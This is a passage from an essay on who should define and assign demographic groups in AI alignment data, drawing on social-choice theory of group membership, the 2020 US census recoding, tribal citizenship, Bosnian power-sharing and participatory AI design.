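Individuals have the best claim over their own placement. *Multinary group identification* (Cho and Ju, 2017) quotes Britain's statistics office, which reasons that belonging to an ethnic group is subjectively meaningful to the person concerned, so there is no objective fact to check their answer against. The objection is that discrimination depends on what other people see. *Data Collection without Definitions* (Darity and Lefebvre, 2024) points out that in American discrimination cases the critical question is how others perceived a person, and the person's actual heritage is largely irrelevant. For example, a landlord who turns away a Sikh because he thinks he is Muslim has still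 discriminated.

The AI developer knows what a label will do inside the system and can change a category in weeks, while a government may take decades. The developer is also the obvious party to blame if the system treats a group badly. But nobody elected the developer to sort people into groups, and it has a commercial reason to prefer groups whose members are cheap to recruit.

### Placement as a voting problem

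The philosopher Asa Kasher and the economist Ariel Rubinstein treated placement as a kind of vote. In the setting of Kasher and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Question "Who Is a J?"*, everyone in a society has an opinion about who is a J, where J can be any group, and a rule turns all these opinions into one official answer. They propose five axioms:

- Consensus: a person whom everyone considers a J is a J, and a person whom nobody considers a J is not.
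- Symmetry: two people get the same result if they hold matching opinions and others hold the same opinions about them.
- Monotonicity: an extra opinion that someone is a J can't cost that person membership, and an extra opinion against can't confer it.
- Independence: a person's result depends only on opinions about that person and on who else turns out to be a J.
- The liberal principle: if anyone considers herself a J, there must be at least one J, and if anyone considers herself not a J, there must be at least one person who is not.

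Self-identification is the only rule that satisfies all five axioms. Sung and Dimitrov (2005) proved in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of "Who Is a J?"* that three of the five are enough for this result, although Kasher and Rubinstein had thought all five were necessary.

The liberal principle applies directly only when the rule would make everyone or no one a J, but the other axioms extend its effect to every case. Someone who doesn't already give special weight to a person's own answer therefore has little reason to accept the principle.

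The result is very different if everyone agrees that some people are Js and some are not, and the official answer has to respect that. Self-identification fails because everyone might claim to be a J. Majority voting fails too. If one person accepts Ann and Ben, another accepts Ann and Cara, and a third accepts Ben and Cara, each candidate has two votes out of three, so all three would count as Js. Kasher and Rubinstein show that if the rule must also respect consensus about each person, and must decide each case only from opinions about that person, the only possible rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed person's opinion always decides.

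In another variant, people sort everyone into unnamed classes. The only rules that satisfy both consensus and independence are then oligarchies, in which two people belong to the same class if every member of a fixed subgroup puts them together.

None of this is an argument for dictators, and Kasher and Rubinstein call their analysis a purely logical exercise. Its use is that anyone who dislikes a result can look for the axiom to give up. Samet and Schmeidler (1998), in *Between Liberalism and Democracy*, give up the liberal principle. They keep monotonicity and symmetry, use the stricter independence in which only opinions about a person affect that person's result, and add duality, which requires the same answer whether people vote on who is a J or on who is not. The rules that remain are now known as consent rules. Person $j$'s own answer stands if and only if

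$$\text{number of people who agree with } j\text{'s answer, including } j \;\ge\; s$$

where $s$ can be anything from 1 to $n/2 + 1$ in a society of $n$ people. When $s$ is 1 this is self-identification, and at the highest value it is majority vote. In a society of 101 people with $s$ set at 11, anyone who finds ten supporters can join. But duality means that the same threshold applies to staying out, so a person who denies being a J becomes one anyway if at least 91 of the other 100 disagree. A later version of the paper allows different thresholds for the two cases, so that joining might take ten supporters while leaving takes none.

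Kasher had earlier proposed a rule that lets existing members decide who belongs. It starts with the people whom everyone accepts, adds anyone accepted by at least one person already in the group, and repeats this until nobody new qualifies. Suppose that, in a set of seven people, everyone accepts Ann and Ben as members and rejects Gus. The rules give different results for the other four.

| Person | Own answer | Others who say "member" | Self-identification | Consent, $s = 2$ | Majority | Members admit newcomers |
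|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | Member | Ann | In | In | Out | In |
| Fay | Member | Gus | In | In | Out | Out |
| Hal | Member | Nobody | In | Out | Out | Out |
| Eve | Not a member | Everyone | Out | In | In | In |

Fay's case shows how the consent rule differs from Kasher's. Her only supporter is Gus. His opinion doesn't count under Kasher's rule because he is not a member, but it does count under the consent rule.

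Most real lists have more than two groups. Cho and Ju assume at least three, with each person in exactly one. They require that a group's membership depend only on opinions about who belongs to it, not on how people divide everyone else among the other groups. Self-identification is again the only rule that meets this requirement, satisfies symmetry, and fixes nobody's group in advance. If people can belong to several groups or to none, many other rules also meet these conditions.

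This makes the theorem an awkward defence of American practice. It applied best to the four races of 1977, when the official rule classified people of mixed ancestry by how their community saw them. By 1997, when OMB preferred self-identification, people could choose more than one race, so the theorem no longer applied. There are still good reasons for self-identification, but they are mainly practical and moral.

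### A tribe that sets its own membership

Self-identification is a poor rule for deciding who belongs to an American Indian tribe. A tribe is a government, and its citizens may vote and share in its property, so a person can't become a citizen just by claiming to be one. Kasher's rule, under which members admit newcomers, fits a tribe better.

Samet and Schmeidler seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They imagine a nation of Hobbits and require that, once a rule has identified the Hobbits, no change in other people's opinions about them can alter the result. Combined with monotonicity, duality and independence, this requirement leaves only self-identification, which seems to reduce a nation's right to define itself to each person's right to join. But the strict independence axiom already excludes any rule under which members judge newcomers, since whether Cara is a member would then depend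 on whether Ann is. Samet and Schmeidler acknowledge that the axiom doesn't suit such rules, and a tribe can reasonably reject it.

The harder problem is how the group uses its authority. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), Julia Martinez, a member of the Pueblo, challenged a rule that admitted the children of men who married outsiders but excluded the children of women who did. The US Supreme Court described a tribe's control over its membership as central to its existence as an independent political community. It held that federal courts could not hear Martinez's claim, so she could challenge the rule only within the institutions that had made it.

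A group also has to start from some set of undisputed members, and Kasher and Rubinstein admit that it is hard to justify one starting set over another. Citizens of the Cherokee Nation trace their descent from rolls that federal officials compiled around 1900. The officials put people whom Cherokees had once enslaved, and their descendants, on a separate Freedmen roll, even when they also had Cherokee ancestors. In 2007 Cherokee voters used their authority over membership to expel about 2,800 descendants of the Freedmen, relying on the distinction that the federal officials had made. A federal court ruled in 2017 that an 1866 treaty protected the descendants' citizenship, and in 2021 the nation's own supreme court struck the words "by blood" from its constitution.

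An alignment project can accept people's own account of their identity when it asks about their values, because it isn't granting citizenship. It should then describe its sample as people who identify as Cherokee, not as citizens of the Cherokee Nation. If it wants to know the nation's position, it has to ask the nation's government.

### A person whom no group accepts

Hal says he is a member, but nobody agrees. When there are only two groups, rejection by one puts him in the other. Cho and Ju point out that with three or more, the consent rule doesn't determine where he goes. The rule's designer can name a default group for such cases or leave Hal in no group. A default group works like the "Other" box, because it collects people who have nothing in common except that other groups rejected them.

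Self-identification avoids the problem, although other people may not treat Hal as a member of the group he names. His own description is enough for a researcher studying what he wants from a chatbot, but one studying whether employers discriminate against him also needs to know how employers classify him. Darity and Lefebvre describe a survey question on "street race", the category that strangers would assign to someone walking past. A project can ask people for both their own identity and their street race, and keep the answers separate without using one to correct the other.

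### How the 2020 census changed people's answers

Self-identification protects people only if nobody changes their answers. Before the 2010 census, Bhatnagar argued that "self-classification" was partly a myth, because the government chooses the categories, reassigns some responses and regroups others for law enforcement. The 2020 census did much more of this.

Software compared the boxes each person ticked with up to six origins they wrote in the form's new spaces, and added a race when an origin didn't seem to fit. *The Multiracial Complication* (Starr and Pao, 2024) gives the example of someone who ticked only White and wrote "Argentina". The software recorded that person as White and Some Other Race, and therefore as multiracial. It recorded a White respondent who wrote "South African" as both White and Black.

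Starr and Pao argue that these changes produced most of the reported rise in the number of multiracial Americans. Multiracial people made up 10.2% of the population in the 2020 census, but a year earlier the American Community Survey, using the old method, had estimated 3.4%. The increase since 2010 was largest among older people, at nearly 700% for those aged 65 and over. If more people had been born to parents of different races, or had come to see themselves as multiracial, the increase should have been largest among the young. The number of Hispanic people whom the Bureau classified as multiracial rose from 3.0 million to 20.3 million, which accounts for about 70% of the total increase.

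The ACS adopted the new methods after 2020, so Starr and Pao could compare its results for 2019 and 2021. The number of Hispanic people recorded as White alone fell by about two thirds, while the number recorded as White and Some Other Race rose roughly eightfold. People are unlikely to have changed their identities that much in two years.

The evidence is strong but indirect. The Census Bureau hasn't published what the old method would have shown, or the full individual answers that would let others work it out. It also introduced the new question and the new software together, so the comparison can't fully separate their effects. Some people may have ticked a second box because the form made them think about their origins.

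The Bureau said the changes more accurately reflected how people identify. Starr and Pao reply that ancestry and identity differ, and that a country of origin is not a race. The software even counted people as Hispanic if they wrote in a Latin American origin after answering that they were not Hispanic. This hides the fact that some descendants of immigrants stop thinking of themselves as Hispanic, which a researcher might want to measure.

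The recoding can also distort data that others collect. If about 3.4% of a poll's respondents tick two races and the pollster weights them to match the census figure of 10.2%, each of them counts three times. Many of the people counted in the census figure ticked only one box, so the pollster would give extra influence to the wrong people. An AI developer who takes targets from the census would make the same mistake.

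### Whether categories need official definitions

The Census Bureau's software needed some definition of White to exclude Argentina from that category. In March 2024, Darity and Lefebvre proposed deleting the definitions from Directive 15 and keeping only the category names. A few weeks later, OMB replaced the 1997 text they were criticising.

They object that the definitions are circular, inconsistent and incomplete, noting for example that only American Indians are required to keep a tie to a community. They also doubt that anyone could apply the phrase "origins in any of the original peoples" literally, since a person has 8,192 ancestors thirteen generations back, or roughly in 1619. Many Black Americans can't name an African country their ancestors came from, and some don't want to define themselves by Africa at all. Under the directive, they can't choose the category without accepting,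 at least symbolically, the government's definition of it.

Darity and Lefebvre argue that deleting the definitions would do very little harm, because hardly any survey prints them and few respondents seem to consider them. Agencies could still write their own when they needed to. Darity and Lefebvre also don't think better drafting would help, since no set of definitions could suit every federal use and also respect how people see themselves.

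This is a convincing case for leaving definitions off the form, but less so for leaving them out of the office that processes the forms, where someone has to decide how to classify a person who writes "Egyptian". Darity and Lefebvre recognise that coding practices define the categories implicitly, whatever the directive's text. But an unwritten definition is harder to challenge than a written one. The National Congress of American Indians could support removing the clause on community ties because the clause was public. Most people whose answers the software changed in 2020 had no way of knowing that it had. If agencies wrote their own definitions, the same answer might also count under different categories in different datasets.

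An alignment project can keep the advantages of both approaches by showing participants only the group names, or an empty box, and publishing the rules its coders follow.

### Groups fixed in advance and groups that form themselves

The political scientist Arend Lijphart faced the question of who should choose the list of groups in his work on power-sharing, in which the main groups in a divided country govern together. In *Power-Sharing, Ethnic Agnosticism, and Political Pragmatism* (1993), he contrasts systems that fix the groups in advance with systems in which groups form themselves. Lebanon's National Pact of 1943 and the Cypriot constitution of 1960 fixed the groups, while in Malaysia ethnic parties formed a flexible coalition. Lijphart thinks the Malaysian system worked much better and concludes that people should determine the groups for themselves.

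Lijphart recommends proportional representation, which gives seats to any party with enough votes, whether it represents an ethnic group or environmentalists. He also recommends that the state fund schools and cultural organisations that voluntary associations set up and run. He calls this approach agnostic because people can disagree about which groups matter, or even about whether the country is deeply divided, and still agree on these institutions.

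Three countries are weak evidence, and Malaysia is a less clear example than Lijphart suggests. Its constitution defines a Malay as someone who is a Muslim, habitually speaks Malay and follows Malay custom, and it allows the government to reserve public jobs and scholarships for Malays and other indigenous peoples. Lebanon fits the argument better. It divided power between Christians and Muslims based on a 1932 census and has not held another since, largely because new figures would threaten that arrangement.

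Bosnia and Herzegovina's constitution, which came out of the 1995 peace agreement, names three "constituent peoples", Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs, and refers to everyone else as "Others". Each constituent people has one member of the three-person presidency and five of the 15 seats in the upper house of parliament. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, could not stand for either. In *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this was discrimination. The court accepted that peace had required the approval of the three peoples, but noted that power-sharing does not have to exclude everyone else completely.

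Bosnians place themselves in these groups. No official checks their ancestry or religion, and they don't need other members' approval. Sejdić could therefore have become eligible by declaring himself a Bosniak, but he would have had to deny that he was Roma. Letting people choose a category doesn't help those whose own category is missing, and it can also frustrate the groups on the list. Željko Komšić won the Croat seat in the presidency four times between 2006 and 2022, and the main Croat parties complain that most of his votes came from Bosniaks.

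Later cases extended the ruling to other people whom the list doesn't fit. Azra Zornić refused to declare any ethnic affiliation and called herself simply a citizen of Bosnia and Herzegovina. In 2014 the court ruled that the constitution could not exclude her either. Ilijaz Pilav, a Bosniak, lived in the Serb-majority part of the country, where voters elect only the Serb member of the presidency. He won his case in 2016. In 2023 a chamber of the court ruled in favour of Slaven Kovačević, a voter who complained that the rules limited his choice of candidates, but the Grand Chamber declared his case inadmissible in June 2025.

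Fifteen years after the first judgment, Bosnia still had not changed its constitution. The upper house must approve any amendment, and every delegate there belongs to one of the three listed peoples, so the groups that benefit from the list can block changes to it.

Bosnia's experience supports Lijphart's warning about fixed lists, but it also shows why negotiators choose them. The leaders of warring groups want guarantees, and a promise that groups may form freely doesn't provide any. Proportional representation wouldn't necessarily give Roma a seat either, since they were less than 1% of the population in the 2013 census and the lower house has only 42 members. But Sejdić could stand for election and seek votes from anyone.

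An alignment project has much less reason to fix its list of groups permanently, because it doesn't have to end a war. Its version of proportional representation would be a procedure that lets people request a new group. Small groups would still need some protection, because a procedure that counts supporters favours larger ones.

### What participants in AI projects can decide

AI developers have asked the public for its views, but they have rarely let the public decide how to group people. In Collective Constitutional AI, participants wrote and voted on statements, but the organisers chose the method that sorted participants into groups. OpenAI's 2025 project asked people only to rank responses. PRISM's researchers decided how to group participants' self-descriptions.

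Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, argues that projects like these can achieve pluralism in a model's outputs without pluralism in the procedure. A model might give several perspectives on a question while its developers alone decide what the categories are. Mushkani wants affected people to have procedural standing, meaning the power to contest and revise a system's categories beyond supplying data to it. The paper distinguishes several forms of participation that developers can easily confuse:

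| Form | What participants can do |
|---|---|
| Consultation | State their views |
| Co-design | Influence the categories or the way the work is organised |
| Delegated authority | Make a particular decision themselves |
| Veto or pause | Stop a release or a use under stated conditions |
| Appeal | Require a named decision-maker to respond to an objection |
| Binding review | Hold up a decision until a set review is complete |

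On this scale, OpenAI's project was consultation. Collective Constitutional AI came closer to co-design of the constitution's content, since participants wrote most of the statements, but not to co-design of the groups.

Mushkani's examples come from research on cities. In one project, people from 30 community organisations helped produce 634 ideas about what makes a public space inclusive, and workshops reduced them to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. Participants then compared pairs of images on these criteria, 37,710 times in all. The training method needed a winner for each pair, so the researchers used majority votes. The method couldn't use the "neutral" answers that many participants gave, which might have meant that an image showed too little or that its good and bad points balanced out.

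In another project, 12 people rated 60 locations, and a model trained on their ratings scored about 45,000 street images. Participants had connected inclusivity with acceptance and belonging, but the model could learn only from what was visible, and a photograph mostly can't show those qualities.

These cases show that a project can consult people at length and still discard much of what they meant, but not that giving participants more power would have produced a better model. All three are Mushkani's earlier projects with colleagues and concern urban scenes, and nobody has yet tested whether the paper's proposed audit improves decisions. Mushkani acknowledges these limits.

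Procedural standing also needs a rule about who has it, which brings back the question of who is a J. If only representatives of listed groups can object to the list, a missing group cannot get onto it, as in Bosnia. A developer can avoid this by letting any participant object, whatever group they belong to. Participation also takes time, so Mushkani treats pay, translation and a duty to respond as requirements, while accepting that the effort should be proportionate. A veto is hard to justify for a small research dataset, but much easier to justify when a public agency uses the categories to assess benefit claims.

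### Designs for alignment projects

Some remedies would give participants more control without stopping a project from reaching a decision.

| Design | Decision it opens to challenge | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text identity with published coding rules | Placement and definitions | Time to code answers, and a risk to privacy |
| Appeal against a category | Placement, definitions and the list | Someone must have the authority to respond |
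| Results under several taxonomies | The list | Smaller groups and more results to interpret |
| Scheduled revision | Definitions and the list | Harder comparisons over time |

#### Free-text identity with published coding rules

Free-text answers were practical in PRISM, which had 1,500 participants, but they can become unmanageable across a whole country, as in India's unpublished caste count of 2011. A language model could now do much of the sorting of answers into groups, but it would need the same safeguards as a human coder. The project should keep the original answers, publish the rule used to assign each one to a group, and never add an identity the person didn't state.

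An online project can also show people the proposed label and ask whether it is right, which the Census Bureau could not easily do on paper. A single question would have settled whether the person who wrote "Argentina" identified with more than one race. But unusual descriptions can reveal who wrote them, so a project may have to restrict access to the original text and publish only the coded groups.

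#### Appeal against a category

Appeals about placement should be simple when little depends on the label. If a chatbot uses the label only to adjust its answers, a user should be able to change it at once without giving a reason. When a job or a benefit depends on the label, people have an incentive to misreport, as they did in Punjab. A consent rule or a requirement for documents may then be justified, despite the risk of wrongly rejecting someone like Hal.

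An appeal about the list affects everyone, so one request shouldn't be enough. A majority vote would be worse, because large groups could keep small ones off. Samet and Schmeidler mention that in most democracies a candidate needs only a modest number of supporters to get on the ballot. A project could likewise add any group that, say, 50 participants request, while leaving each person free to join it or not. Very small groups would need a lower threshold or active recruitment.

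Letting people petition for new groups would be dangerous if all groups had equal weight, since a faction could gain influence by splitting into several groups and petitioning for each one. Weighting groups by population would remove that incentive, as would using the new groups only to evaluate the model.

Someone also has to decide appeals. A developer that reviews its own categories has a conflict of interest, but an outside reviewer helps only if the categories are open to review. Under New York City's Local Law 144, for example, the independent auditor of hiring software can't add a missing group to the required calculations.

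#### Results under several taxonomies

A developer could calculate each model's worst-group score three times, grouping people by census categories, by their own descriptions of themselves, and by clusters found in their answers. If the same model does best all three times, the dispute over how to define the groups matters less for choosing a model. If the ranking changes, the result depends on how the groups are defined. In the earlier policy vote example, merging two groups reversed the maximin result.

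The developer should announce the taxonomies before seeing the results, because otherwise it could report only those that make the model look good. It can publish evaluations of one model under several taxonomies, but if training uses groups, someone still has to choose which ones.

#### Scheduled revision

The US government revised Directive 15 after 20 years and then again after another 27. AI companies release new models far more often, so they could review their categories whenever they collect a new dataset. They could also set conditions that start a review early, such as a large share of participants in "Other" or many similar write-in answers. Mushkani recommends keeping a log of contested categories and the alternatives considered, which would save the next reviewers from starting over.

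Categories could expire unless someone renews them, so that groups already on the list can't keep the list unchanged by refusing to act. Frequent changes would make it harder to tell whether a new model treats people better than the last one. A developer can limit this problem by scoring each model under both the old and new lists for at least one release, but only if it kept the original answers.
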